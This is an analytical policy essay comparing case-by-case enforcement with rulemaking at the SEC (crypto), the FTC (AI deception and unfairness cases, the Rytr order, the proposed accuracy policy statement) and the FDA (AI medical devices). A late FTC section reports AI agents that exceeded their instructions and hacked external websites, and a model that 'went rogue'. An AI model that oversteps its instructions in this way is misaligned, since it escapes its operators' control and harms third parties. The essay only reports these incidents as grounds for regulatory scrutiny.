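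Judge Stephanos Bibas, who wrote a separate opinion in that case, gave examples that are hard to classify under the Howey test. Filecoin holders can use the token to rent storage space on strangers' hard drives, but some may have bought it hoping its price would rise. Ether, the currency of the Ethereum network, no longer depends on any central promoter. A token might therefore start as a security and stop being one as its network matures.

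Even when a token clearly is a security, the rules can fit it badly. Brokers must keep "physical possession or control" of their customers' securities, and Coinbase said that SEC staff generally did not accept holding the secret codes that control a token as meeting this requirement. It is also unclear who should register a token if nobody runs its network.

### From one report to dozens of lawsuits

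In a July 2017 report on an organisation called The DAO, the SEC said for the first time that tokens could be securities. Investors had paid in ether for tokens that let them vote on projects and share in the earnings. The SEC concluded that these tokens met the Howey test, but it charged nobody. It warned other companies that whether their own tokens were securities would depend on the "particular facts and circumstances". The SEC had started gently, much as it did in *Cady, Roberts*, but The DAO was an easy case because its tokens resembled shares. In 2019 SEC staff published a longer list of factors for companies to consider.

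According to Bibas, the SEC spent the next few years mainly on serious fraud and sued only a few sellers of tokens that had practical uses. Thousands of token sales went ahead without trouble, and the market grew to $3 trillion. Then prices crashed, and in November 2022 the exchange FTX collapsed and turned out to be a fraud.

The SEC's chair, Gary Gensler, now pursued the exchanges. The consultancy Cornerstone Research counted 46 crypto enforcement actions in 2023, up from 30 in 2022. The 2023 actions included suits against Binance on June 5, Coinbase on June 6 and Kraken in November, accusing each of operating without registration.

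The first two suits gave other companies confusing guidance. The SEC named six tokens as securities in its complaint against Coinbase but not in its complaint against Binance, even though Binance also listed them. It did the reverse with three others. The SEC said it was only giving examples, but another exchange could not tell from the two complaints which tokens to drop.

Judges also disagreed with one another. In 2020 the SEC sued Ripple Labs over its sales of a token called XRP. In July 2023 Judge Analisa Torres ruled that Ripple's direct sales to institutions were investment contracts, because those buyers expected Ripple to use their money to raise the token's value. She ruled that its sales on exchanges were not, because buyers there could not know whether they were paying Ripple or some other seller. The ruling gave professional investors more protection than it gave buyers on exchanges,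 who needed it more. Eighteen days later Judge Jed Rakoff, of the same Manhattan court, refused to distinguish between the two kinds of sale in a case against Terraform Labs.

Appeals normally settle such disagreements, but in crypto they kept ending without a ruling. This happened in two earlier token cases, against Telegram and LBRY. In January 2025 Coinbase won permission for an early appeal on whether crypto assets are investment contracts, according to Blockworks' *‘Arbitrary and capricious’ strikes again*, but the SEC dropped its case the next month. Ripple and the SEC abandoned their appeals that August. Ripple still had to pay a $125 million penalty, and the disagreement between the two Manhattan judges remained unresolved.

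### Coinbase asks for rules

Coinbase petitioned the SEC for rules in July 2022, almost a year before the SEC sued it. It wanted the agency to explain which tokens were securities and to adapt its registration, disclosure and custody requirements to those tokens. After nine months without an answer, Coinbase asked a court to make the SEC respond.

The SEC refused the petition by three votes to two on December 15, 2023 (Morrison Foerster, *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for December 2023*). It explained in a single paragraph that it did not agree that existing law was unworkable, that it might learn something from its current work on crypto, and that it had other priorities. The two dissenters, Peirce and Uyeda (2023), wrote in *Statement Regarding Denial of Petition for Rulemaking* that the SEC should have held public discussions and then issued guidance or rules as needed.

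Coinbase asked the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, to order the SEC to start writing rules. On January 13, 2025, the court required only that the SEC better explain its refusal. Judge Ambro, who had also written the *Wyndham* decision, found the refusal arbitrary because the SEC had barely explained it. The agency had stated its disagreement in a single sentence, which gave the judges nothing to review. It had also pointed to all 43 rules on its agenda without explaining why they mattered more. Any of the SEC's three reasons could have been enough if properly explained.

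The court refused everything else Coinbase wanted. Under *Chenery*, the SEC could apply an old statute to a new technology without first writing a rule. A company that lacked fair notice could raise that as a defence when the SEC sued, but the lack of notice was no reason to order a rulemaking. Coinbase's evidence that the SEC had changed its mind consisted of remarks by individual officials, and Ambro did not find this persuasive. Coinbase had itself told investors in 2021 that such remarks were not official policy.

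Courts will order an agency to write a rule only in extreme circumstances. Ambro's example was a workplace safety regulator that had failed for almost ten years to limit exposure to the carcinogen hexavalent chromium. The regulator itself estimated that a working lifetime of exposure could cause 88 to 342 extra cancer deaths per thousand workers. Coinbase's interests, by contrast, were mainly economic. A group petitioning for rules on AI and biological weapons could argue that lives were at stake, but it would struggle to produce figures as solid as the regulator's.

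Bibas agreed with the whole ruling but raised a constitutional problem that the court did not have to decide. The SEC was seeking penalties from exchanges to punish and deter them, not to compensate victims, so he thought due process required clearer notice. The SEC had sent contradictory signals. Its lawyer would not tell the court whether Bitcoin was a security, although Gensler had called it a "non-security commodity" earlier that year. Coinbase screened new tokens with a questionnaire based on the Howey test, and when the SEC used the questionnaire as evidence that the company had been on notice, Bibas asked why anyone would then try to comply.

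His opinion does not bind other courts, and Torres had already rejected Ripple's fair notice defence for its sales to institutions. But he suggested a modest solution, which was that the SEC could "just state its position on crypto assets unequivocally", without necessarily making a rule. That would have taken little effort and removed much of the uncertainty.

### The case for what the SEC did

Gensler (2023), in *Statement on the Denial of a Rulemaking Petition*, argued that the law was already clear enough. Congress had defined securities broadly so that promoters could not escape the law by inventing new kinds of investment. He cited seven court decisions that had applied existing law to tokens, and said no court had found the existing test unworkable. His list left out *Ripple*, the decision that had caused the most confusion. But he was right about the simpler cases, such as a start-up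 that sells tokens to pay for its work and promises buyers a profit. Even Bibas accepted that some tokens were merely attempts to evade securities law.

The SEC also believed that many companies understood the law and chose to ignore it. Its enforcement director, Gurbir Grewal, complained of "wholesale noncompliance" (Fortune, 2023). Part of Coinbase's objection was that compliance would be expensive or impossible, not that the law was unclear. The appeals court had limited sympathy for this, since laws often forbid things that people would like to do. But companies that tried to cooperate did not always succeed. According to Bibas, the brokers eToro and Cumberland accepted Gensler's invitation to "come in and register", then learned that they could deal only in Bitcoin and Ether.

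Special rules might also have made a dangerous industry look respectable, as the economists Stephen Cecchetti and Kim Schoenholtz argued in the Financial Times soon after FTX collapsed. FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been one of the best-known supporters of a tailored crypto bill earlier that year, and customers might have trusted his exchange even more if the bill had passed. But enforcement didn't protect FTX's customers either, because the SEC didn't sue Bankman-Fried until December 2022, after the money was gone.

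### The SEC changes sides

Under President Trump, the SEC dropped its cases against Coinbase in February 2025, Kraken in March and Binance in May. It said its decision on Coinbase did not reflect any view of the merits.

On March 17, 2026, the SEC published an interpretation of how securities law applies to crypto. Davis Wright Tremaine's *SEC Proposes New Rules for Investment Contracts Involving Crypto Assets* (2026) notes that the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) joined in this guidance, which sorted tokens into categories. The guidance gave companies some of the clarity that Coinbase had requested more than three and a half years earlier, without a full rulemaking.

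The SEC then proposed binding rules, called Regulation Crypto Assets, in a 401-page release on August 18. They rest on a distinction between a token and the promises that a company makes when selling it. A token that is not itself a security can still be part of an investment contract if the seller promises work that should raise its value. Paul Atkins, the new chair, described the main terms in *SEC Chair Atkins on Regulation Crypto Assets*:

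- A start-up could raise up to $5 million over four years without the usual registration.
- A larger project could raise up to $75 million a year, but would have to publish financial statements, with an audit above certain amounts.
- Once a company certified that it had finished or stopped the essential work it had promised, and met some other conditions, the SEC would no longer treat the token as part of an investment contract.

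The last of these, a safe harbour, would give companies a way to show that a token was no longer subject to securities law. The SEC's lawsuits had never given them one. Comments closed on October 20, according to EconoTimes' *SEC Sets Oct. 20 Deadline for Comments on Crypto Offering Plan* (2026), and the rules are still a proposal.

Atkins wants Congress to pass a statute because he thinks a "future rogue regulator" could undo his work if it rested on rules alone. The main candidate is the CLARITY Act, which would divide responsibility for crypto between the SEC and the CFTC. According to Amendment's *Digital Asset Market Clarity Act of 2025*, a token could move from the SEC to the CFTC after its blockchain qualified as "mature".

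The House passed the CLARITY Act in July 2025, but the bill has stalled in the Senate. On September 15, 2026, a motion to take it up failed 49 to 50, short of the 60 votes it needed (EconoTimes, *Lummis Says CLARITY Act Would Address Crypto Market Abuse After Senate Setback*, 2026). Many Democrats wanted stronger ethics provisions to deal with the president's crypto interests (Crypto in America, *New Clarity Act text lands before key Senate vote*, 2026). In mid-November, Senator Cynthia Lummis was still trying to answer Democrats' objections (Daodu, *Will the CLARITY Act Pass Before the New Congress Takes Over*, 2026). If the bill does not pass before the new Congress begins in January, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

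### Was the problem the method or the people?

The law firm Davis Polk suggests that rulemaking might have given investors better protection, the industry more certainty and the SEC a more permanent achievement. The firm is probably right about certainty, but permanence is more doubtful. The SEC under Gensler did write one rule that affected crypto, which in February 2024 widened the agency's definition of a securities dealer in a way that could cover some decentralised trading. A federal judge in Texas struck the rule down that November, and the SEC's new leaders dropped the appeal.

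Much of what the industry disliked came from Gensler's views rather than his method. He believed the vast majority of tokens were securities. A rule saying so would have made companies' legal position clear, but many would have hated it. Atkins could have relaxed the law without writing any rules, by not suing. Even with leaders who wanted to write crypto rules, the SEC took almost nineteen months from the change of president to propose Regulation Crypto Assets.

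The SEC's crypto policy was so unclear and collapsed so quickly because the agency made it through lawsuits. It developed its position in cases against whichever companies it happened to sue, and trial judges who disagreed did not have to follow one another's rulings. New leaders could then end the three biggest cases in about four months without asking for public comment.

*Cady, Roberts* lasted because an appeals court adopted its principle within seven years. The SEC never got an appeals court to adopt its position on crypto exchanges. An AI regulator that wanted its cases to outlast a change of president would do well to start with a clear violation and get an appeals court to rule on it before suing much of the industry.

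### The SEC's two approaches to AI

In July 2023 the SEC proposed a rule on what it called predictive data analytics. It worried that brokers and investment advisers could use AI to steer customers towards choices that made money for the firm. For example, a trading app might learn which messages lead each user to trade more often. Firms would have had to find such conflicts of interest and eliminate them or neutralise their effects, and telling customers about them would not have been enough.

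The proposal covered almost any algorithm or model that predicted or guided investment behaviour, and critics complained that this could include an ordinary spreadsheet. In June 2025 the SEC's new leadership withdrew the proposal along with thirteen others.

Meanwhile, the SEC brought cases against companies that lied about their AI. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, agreed to pay a total of $400,000. Delphia had said it used clients' data to make its AI better at picking investments, but it had no such system. The SEC kept bringing such cases after the change of president. In April 2025 it sued Albert Saniger, the founder of a shopping app called Nate. He had allegedly raised more than $40 million by claiming that AI completed customers' purchases, when workers were doing it by hand.

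The cases survived and the rule did not, but this is weak evidence about which method is better, because the cases dealt with a much easier problem. Appointees of both parties agree that companies should not lie to investors, and the SEC did not need a new theory of AI to enforce that. It could use the same law against a developer that lied to investors about its safety tests, but probably not against one that disclosed it had done none.

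## What has the FTC's case-by-case approach to AI produced?

The FTC's cases have established fairly clearly that a company must not lie about what its AI can do. They have produced much less law on how careful a developer must be to prevent its AI from harming people. New commissioners undid the case that went furthest toward setting such a standard, over a writing tool called Rytr, after only fifteen months. No FTC case has yet dealt with a catastrophic risk, though the agency is now investigating leading AI developers.

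### What Section 5 forbids

Section 5 of the FTC Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. It neither mentions nor exempts AI. The FTC explained the two terms in policy statements in the early 1980s, and Congress later wrote the unfairness test into the Act.

A practice is deceptive if:

1. a statement, omission or practice is likely to mislead consumers
2. those consumers are acting reasonably in the circumstances
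3. the point is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what they buy or do.

The FTC has to identify a claim that people would take seriously, but it does not have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone. Sayyed, the FTC's director of policy planning from 2018 to 2021, explains in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission’s Proposed Policy Statement* (2026) that vague boasts such as "like an expert in your pocket" usually count as puffery, which is not legally actionable. When a company only implies a claim and the implication is not obvious, the FTC needs evidence, such as a survey, that consumers inferred it.

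The unfairness test instead requires actual or likely injury that is substantial, not reasonably avoidable and not outweighed by benefits. It is the more important test for AI safety because it doesn't require a false statement, so it could apply to a dangerous model whose developer had promised nothing.

### Do settlements add up to law?

Most companies settle with the FTC, so courts have rarely decided how these tests apply to new technology. In *The FTC and the New Common Law of Privacy* (2014), the law professors Daniel Solove and Woodrow Hartzog argued that the settlements had become a kind of common law. Privacy lawyers studied FTC complaints and consent orders much as they studied court decisions, and advised their clients accordingly. The FTC had also gradually moved from holding companies to their own privacy policies towards standards that applied whatever a company had promised.

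Gus Hurwitz, another law professor, replied in *Data Security and the FTC's UnCommon Law* (2016) that this process lacks the safeguards that make common law reliable. A common-law judge decides disputes that other people bring, after hearing both sides, and a higher court can correct the result. The FTC chooses whom to sue, writes the complaint and negotiates the settlement. A company may settle even when the FTC's case is weak, because fighting would cost more, so many settlements don't show that the FTC's reading of the law is right.

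Both arguments are persuasive, but they concern different things. Solove and Hartzog describe how companies behave, and a lawyer who ignored the FTC's settlements would give bad advice. Hurwitz asks whether the law requires what the settlements demand. The *Wyndham* court took a middle view, finding the FTC's complaints more useful as warnings than its consent orders. Hurwitz's objection matters most when the FTC tries a new legal theory, because a settlement lets the theory spread through an industry before any judge has examined it.

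### Why rules have been worth more since 2021

For decades the FTC went straight to federal court for injunctions and persuaded judges to order refunds as well. The Supreme Court unanimously ended those refund orders in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), a case in which the FTC had won $1.27 billion from payday lenders that misled borrowers about the cost of their loans. The Court held that the part of the FTC Act the agency had used allowed injunctions but not orders to pay money.

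The FTC can still obtain money by other routes, but they work much better when a company has broken a specific rule:

| What the company violated | Can a court order refunds? | Can it impose a fine? |
|---|---|---|
| Section 5's general ban | Only after the FTC wins an in-house case, and then proves that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent | Not usually for a first violation |
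| A specific FTC rule | Yes | Yes, if the company knew or should have known that it was breaking the rule |
| An earlier FTC order against the same company | Yes | Yes |

Some statutes give the FTC the same powers that a rule would. The FTC obtained $2.5 billion from Amazon under a law on online subscriptions (Mufarrige, 2026, *Prepared Remarks for Venable Advertising Law Symposium*). By contrast, the FTC accused the dating app OkCupid of secretly sharing users' data and hiding it since 2014, but the settlement only banned future misrepresentations (Duball, 2026, *IAPP Global Summit 2026*). The amounts aren't directly comparable because Amazon is a much bigger company, but the FTC could make a far stronger threat against Amazon.

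If a frontier developer carelessly released a dangerous model and the FTC had written no rule on the subject, the agency's first case against the developer would probably end with an order about its future conduct and no fine.

### The AI cases

The FTC's case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, settled in December 2023, is the closest the agency has come to a case about AI safety. Between 2012 and 2020, Rite Aid used facial recognition in hundreds of shops to spot suspected shoplifters. The FTC alleged that the company had not tested the system's accuracy before using it and had filled its database with poor-quality images. Staff followed, searched or publicly accused innocent customers, including an 11-year-old girl. False matches were more likely in shops in largely Black and Asian communities.

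The FTC alleged that Rite Aid's use of facial recognition without reasonable precautions was unfair, so it did not need to show that the company had lied about the technology. The settlement barred Rite Aid from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years and made it delete the images and any models it had built from them. It also required the company to test similar systems before using them and regularly afterwards. The FTC could write a comparable order for a frontier developer, but it acted against Rite Aid only after years of injuries.

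In September 2024 the FTC announced five cases together as Operation AI Comply. The table covers all but the one against Rytr, along with some later cases.

| Company | What the FTC alleged | Legal theory | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoNotPay (2024) | Sold a "robot lawyer" without testing whether it performed as well as a human one | Deception | $193,000, a notice to past subscribers, and no such claims without evidence |
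| Ascend Ecom, Ecommerce Empire Builders and FBA Machine (2024) | Each promised large profits from online shops that supposedly used AI | Deception, and breaking the FTC's rule on selling business opportunities | Courts temporarily halted all three businesses |
| Evolv (2024) | Exaggerated how well its AI scanners found weapons | Deception | No unsupported claims, and some schools could cancel their contracts |
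| IntelliVision (2025) | Claimed without good evidence that its facial recognition was free of racial and gender bias | Deception | No such claims without evidence |
| Workado (2025) | Said its detector of AI-written text was 98.3% accurate, when its tests found 53.2% on non-academic writing | Deception | No accuracy claims without evidence, and a notice to customers |
| Air AI (2025) | Sold AI that could supposedly replace customer service staff, with false promises about earnings | Deception, and breaking FTC rules on sales practices | The FTC asked a court to stop the claims |

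In August 2026 the FTC finalised orders requiring Cox Media Group and two other firms to pay a total of $930,000 for what it said were false claims to offer an AI-powered marketing service called "Active Listening". The ACLU (2026), a civil liberties group, noted in comments to the agency that the FTC had used a different law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, in a settlement announced in July 2026 with RentGrow, whose tenant-screening tool had produced inaccurate reports.

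The deception cases fit Solove and Hartzog's account fairly well. They began under President Biden's commissioners and continued under President Trump's, and a company could easily tell that it should test its product before advertising a result. But this principle is much older than AI. In the DoNotPay case, the FTC had to decide only whether the company had evidence for its claims, not how good a robot lawyer must be.

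### How the FTC made and unmade the Rytr order

Rytr sold an AI tool that wrote emails, articles and other text. It also wrote customer reviews until the FTC intervened. A subscriber could enter a few words about a product and receive a detailed review full of specifics the subscriber had never mentioned. According to the FTC, some subscribers produced hundreds of reviews, and a few produced tens of thousands.

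The FTC argued that Rytr had given its subscribers the means to deceive people, but the complaint did not allege that anyone had published a false review written with the tool. The FTC also argued that the service was unfair because it was likely to flood the market with fake reviews and had little legitimate use. The commissioners approved the settlement by three votes to two. Rytr paid nothing, but it could no longer offer a service for generating reviews.

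Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, the two Republican commissioners, dissented. According to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC*, Ferguson argued that unfairness requires proof of substantial injury that people cannot avoid. He also argued that punishing a developer because other people might misuse a general-purpose tool would stretch the FTC's authority and discourage innovation.

The majority's suspicion was reasonable, since it is hard to think of an honest reason for one customer to need tens of thousands of reviews. The order was also narrow, because Rytr could keep selling the rest of its product. But the FTC had access to the company's records and still did not connect those reviews to a single published fake. Its prediction of harm was plausible, but the Act requires harm to be "likely".

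President Trump made Ferguson chair of the FTC in January 2025. That July the administration's AI Action Plan called for agencies to remove obstacles to AI innovation, and in December the FTC set the Rytr order aside. Mufarrige, who runs the FTC's consumer protection bureau, gave two legal reasons. The first was that the complaint had not shown that Rytr knew, or had reason to know, that any particular customer would use the tool to break the law. The second was that the complaint had neither shown that injury was likely nor properly accounted for the tool's benefits.

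The two outvoted commissioners prevailed a year later because the Commission's membership had changed. No judge ever examined either side's theory, so companies still don't know which one is right. This is the weakness Hurwitz described.

In August 2024, a month before it announced the Rytr settlement, the FTC issued a rule banning businesses from buying and selling fake reviews. That rule was still in force when the FTC set the Rytr order aside. The new commissioners could not have repealed the rule without another rulemaking. But all five commissioners had supported it, so its survival also reflects broad agreement.

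### Cases, but no AI rules

The FTC's current leaders say they prefer cases to rules. Mufarrige told a privacy conference in January 2026 that "there's no appetite for anything AI-related" among the agency's planned rules (Coyer, 2026, *FTC to Avoid AI Regs, Focus on Kids’ Privacy, Sparing Rulemaking*). Commissioner Mark Meador, speaking for himself at a conference later that year, said the FTC would not issue "ex ante regulations to set rules of the road for everybody". He expected each enforcement action to serve as notice to the rest of the market. Duball reports that his reason was that problems keep appearing that nobody had thought of a year earlier. Justice Murphy made much the same argument in *Chenery*.

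In March 2026 Mufarrige said that he did support narrow rules where Congress had given the FTC authority and strong evidence showed a clear market failure. By then, the FTC had begun work on rules about hidden rental fees and subscriptions. It had learned what companies were doing wrong from the many cases it had brought on those practices. An AI safety rule could not yet meet Mufarrige's standard, and if the FTC waits for harm before acting, such a rule might not meet it until after a serious accident.

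The FTC can also study an industry without suing anyone or writing a rule. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Alphabet, to explain how they evaluate and monitor the effects of companion chatbots on children and teenagers. It could use the same power to ask every frontier developer about its tests for biological risks.

### The proposed statement on "suppression of accuracy"

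The FTC's leaders do not want AI rules, but on July 1, 2026 the agency proposed a policy statement that would affect almost every AI model. *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) explains how the agency thinks the ban on deception applies to AI. A December 2025 executive order had directed the FTC to issue the statement, and the commissioners approved the proposal 2–0.

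The FTC argues that companies selling AI have led consumers to expect the most accurate and useful answers the technology can give. A company that secretly trains its model to pursue some other goal may therefore be deceiving them. Inside Privacy (2026), a blog by the law firm Covington, explains that this argument does not cover "hallucinations", the false statements that models produce because of technical limits. A company could also protect itself by clearly and prominently telling users about the other goal.

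The FTC's main target is state law, especially a Colorado act on discrimination by AI systems. Suppose an employer ranks job applicants with a model that its developer has adjusted to reject fewer women. In the FTC's view, the employer expected the most accurate ranking, so the developer may have deceived the employer by not mentioning the adjustment. The FTC also said that federal law implicitly overrides a state law that conflicts with it in this way.

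The proposal has a sound core. If a developer secretly trained a chatbot to recommend its advertisers' products, most people would call that deceptive. But commenters found serious problems with the rest:

- **Evidence:** The FTC cited a report that users accept more than 90% of AI answers without checking them. Sayyed points out that this shows people rely on the answers, not what they believe about how companies train the models.
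- **Accuracy:** Developers cannot avoid making choices. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF's *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier* (2026) explains that a model is not very useful until its developer has trained it to prefer some answers over others, so it has no neutral original version to go back to.
- **Free speech:** The FTC would be judging which views distort the truth. The same groups warn that a future Commission could use this power against what models say about climate science or vaccines.
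- **Discrimination:** The ACLU argues that choosing whom to hire is conduct, not speech, and that consumers may reasonably expect AI tools to obey civil rights laws.
- **State law:** EPIC's *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026) objects that only Congress can decide to override state AI laws, and it has repeatedly failed to do so. Sayyed adds that a company could obey both governments by following Colorado's law and telling its users.

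Sayyed's last point seems decisive against the FTC's claim about Colorado, because the FTC itself says that disclosure would prevent deception.

The proposal could also affect safety measures. It exempts cybersecurity restrictions and refusals to produce content that the First Amendment does not protect. Much of the biology that might help someone make a weapon is lawful to publish, so a developer that quietly made its model less helpful there might not qualify for an exemption. A general public statement about the safeguard would probably remove the legal risk, and it need not reveal how to get around the safeguard. Sayyed asked the FTC to confirm that ordinary safety training and refusals are legal if they match a company's published policies.

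Comments closed on July 31. As of early December 2026 the FTC does not appear to have issued a final version.

### Is it guidance or a rule?

Legally, the proposal is guidance, so the FTC would still have to prove deception in every case. After *Loper Bright*, a court would interpret Section 5 for itself. Inviting comments does not change this, although BCLP's *Ctrl + Alt + Deceive?* (2026) calls the invitation a curious step for what is normally the least binding form of guidance.

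In substance, the proposal looks more like a rule than a policy statement. Courts have long asked whether a supposed policy statement leaves the agency and companies free to act differently. This one describes a new category of deception for a whole industry and claims to displace state laws that companies must otherwise obey. Sayyed argues that the FTC could get those effects only through a Magnuson-Moss rulemaking, with its hearings and extra notices. That is probably right, since guidance alone cannot bind anyone.

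The proposal could still change what developers do. Developers might face an FTC investigation if they follow Colorado's law and a state lawsuit if they don't. Many would probably add a disclosure rather than test the FTC's theory in court. The FTC would then have changed the industry's behaviour without completing a rulemaking or winning a case.

### How much of this applies to catastrophic risk?

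Deception law could apply to a developer that lied about its safety tests. Claims about safety are normally presumed to be material. Zweifel-Keegan notes that the FTC could enforce the safety commitments that leading developers made at the White House in September 2026. But deception law protects people from being misled when they buy or use a product, and the victims of an engineered pandemic might never have used the model or read its developer's promises. A developer could also avoid liability for deception by promising very little.

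Unfairness does not depend on promises, but the word "likely" is a serious obstacle. The worst AI disasters may be improbable in any given year and still well worth preventing. The FTC has sometimes taken severity into account. In a 1984 case, it found that a tractor maker had acted unfairly by failing to warn farmers properly that hot fuel could spray from the tank. Very few tractors had injured anyone, but at least one person had died and eleven others had suffered burns, and a warning was cheap. In its 2016 *LabMD* decision, the FTC said that a large enough potential injury could make a practice unfair even if the injury was improbable. An appeals court temporarily blocked the order that year and said this was an unreasonable reading of "likely", but it later decided the case on other grounds, so the question remains open.

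The FTC's reasons for abandoning the Rytr order would make such a case even harder. If the agency must show that a developer had reason to know a particular customer would break the law, it could almost never act before someone misused a model to build a weapon.

The FTC has more room to act when an AI system causes harm by itself. On September 30, 2026, it confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies over possible dangers to consumers (Associated Press, 2026, *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers*). The companies had recently disclosed that their AI agents had gone beyond their instructions and hacked external websites. The investigation also covers METR, an organisation that evaluates models for dangerous abilities (Capelouto and Gold, 2026, *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR*). It began before the incident in which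 an unreleased OpenAI model went rogue, so that incident did not prompt it.

A few days earlier, Ferguson had said that this was not the time for new laws, and that companies should not avoid responsibility for such incidents by talking about an AI agent as if it were a person. "If someone tells a tool to do something, and the tool does it", he said, nobody would ask what to do about the tool. This view is consistent with his dissent in Rytr, since a company that runs an agent controls it much more directly than a company that sells a writing tool controls its customers.

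He also said that "audit trails tell the real story", which Zweifel-Keegan reads as creating a de facto federal standard for keeping detailed logs of what agents do. That reading goes too far, because a chair's remark at a conference does not bind anyone and the next chair may not agree with it. Companies would still be wise to keep the logs.

If the investigation leads to a case, the FTC could allege that a company acted unfairly by testing hacking agents without containing them properly. It could cite real incidents, as it did with Rite Aid. A settlement could require outside tests of the containment, with fines if the company broke the agreement. But the order would bind only that company, and others could keep running similar tests with weaker precautions.

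## What does the FDA's product-by-product review show?

The FDA reviews medical devices one at a time, usually before a company may sell them. This resembles case-by-case enforcement, except that the decision comes before any harm. The FDA's record shows that a decision about one product can set binding conditions for later ones. The record is less encouraging for products that keep changing or have no fixed purpose. The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* reports that by September 2026 the FDA had authorised more than 1,600 AI devices, but none that used generative AI, the technology behind chatbots.

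### Three routes to market

Software counts as a device if it has a medical purpose such as diagnosis, although Congress has exempted some kinds. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains that the FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk, and that the class largely determines what a company must show before selling one. IntuitionLabs' *FDA AI-Enabled Medical Device Authorization Pathways* (2026) counted how many of the 1,614 AI devices on the FDA's list in early September had taken each route:

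| Route | Usual risk | What the company must show | AI devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | Moderate | The device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market | 1,553 |
| De Novo classification | Low or moderate, with nothing similar on the market | General requirements, plus any conditions for this type of device, make it reasonably safe and effective | 40 |
| Premarket approval | High | Clinical evidence shows that this particular device is safe and effective | 21 |

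The first route is named after a section of the statute. Two devices are substantially equivalent if they have the same intended use and any technical differences raise no new questions about safety or effectiveness.

*Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee and Youn, 2026) found that the FDA authorised an average of two AI devices a year between 1995 and 2015, and 331 in 2025. More than three quarters of those authorised since 2023 were for radiology, where software typically looks for one thing in one kind of image.

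### How one decision becomes a rule

In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, which examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness. The device gives a result without a doctor reviewing the image. Nothing similar was on the market, so the maker used the De Novo route.

The FDA placed the software in the moderate-risk class and attached "special controls", conditions for every device of that type. Among other things, a company must test its software's accuracy in patients, provide training on how to take good photographs, and have a protocol for judging which software changes could affect safety. The FDA added these conditions to its published regulations. The next company with a similar product, Eyenuk, could then take the easier 510(k) route in 2020 by comparing its software to IDx-DR, but it had to meet the same conditions.

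A decision on one application therefore bound every later company with an equivalent product. In *Wyman-Gordon*, most justices thought the labour board could not do this in a case about one employer. The FDA can do it without notice and comment because Congress gave it that power. De Novo also largely resolves Justice Jackson's complaint in *Chenery*, since the FDA has to say what the next applicant must do.

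The main drawback is that the first applicant has a lot of influence. The FDA writes the conditions while reviewing one company's product and evidence, and competitors get no formal chance to comment before the conditions bind them. If a frontier AI regulator worked this way, the first developer to seek permission for a new kind of model might get conditions that suited its own testing methods.

### How much testing comes first?

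Some AI devices pass FDA review with little testing before sale. RAPS (2025), a professional society for regulatory staff, reported on a study of all 903 AI devices on the FDA's list in August 2024. Almost a quarter of the public summaries stated that no performance study had been done, and about half of the devices had no reported clinical performance study. IntuitionLabs cites a later analysis of 1,357 devices, in which only three had evidence about patient outcomes such as death or hospital readmission.

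These studies relied on public summaries, which may leave out tests that the FDA saw. Some devices also need little clinical evidence. For example, a program that measures heart size on a scan can be checked against experts' measurements. But doctors choosing between products have only the public summaries to rely on.

In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025), Branden Lee and colleagues found that 60 of 950 AI devices had been recalled, for a total of 182 recalls. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. The researchers suspected that limited clinical testing was partly to blame. That is plausible, but the study could not show that more testing would have prevented the recalls. Also, a software recall often means an update rather than withdrawal from the market.

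Clearance by similarity would be especially risky for frontier AI. A developer could argue that each new model was only slightly more capable than its last cleared model. After ten such clearances, the latest model might be far more dangerous than the only one that had a full review. A regulator could prevent this by comparing every new model to the last fully reviewed one, or by requiring a new full review whenever a model gained a listed dangerous capability.

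### Approving changes in advance

The FDA normally evaluates a device as it exists on a particular date. If a company later makes a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, it usually has to apply again. This process works better for a hip implant than for an AI model that its maker wants to retrain every few months.

The FDA's answer is the predetermined change control plan, which a company submits along with its application. According to Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, a plan has three parts:

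1. a list of the specific changes the company intends to make
2. the method for each change, including the data it will use, the tests the new version must pass, and when it will go back to the old version
3. an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together.

If the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make those changes without applying again, but it must follow the plan exactly. Selling a device that departs from its plan can be illegal. The device must also keep its original intended use, as two of the FDA's examples illustrate:

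| Device | Change that a plan can cover | Change that needs a new application |
|---|---|---|
| Patient monitor | Retraining the model to give fewer false alarms | Claiming to predict something new |
| Tool for examining skin lesions | Running on more smartphones whose cameras are good enough | Adding heat imaging, or offering the tool directly to patients |

The maker of Fibresolve, which helps diagnose a disease that scars the lungs, has updated the software under its plan. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* explains that the new version had to meet the original targets for detecting the disease and ruling it out. The company had to test the new version on patients whose data was not used for training, and check that it did no worse than the old version for particular groups of patients.

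The FDA developed these plans through individual decisions before it had a specific law or guidance on them. It proposed the idea in a 2019 discussion paper and authorised plans as early as 2020, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Congress gave it express authority in December 2022. The FDA issued final guidance for AI devices in December 2024 and replaced it with a new version in August 2025. The early cases let the agency try the idea on real products before it told the whole industry how to use it.

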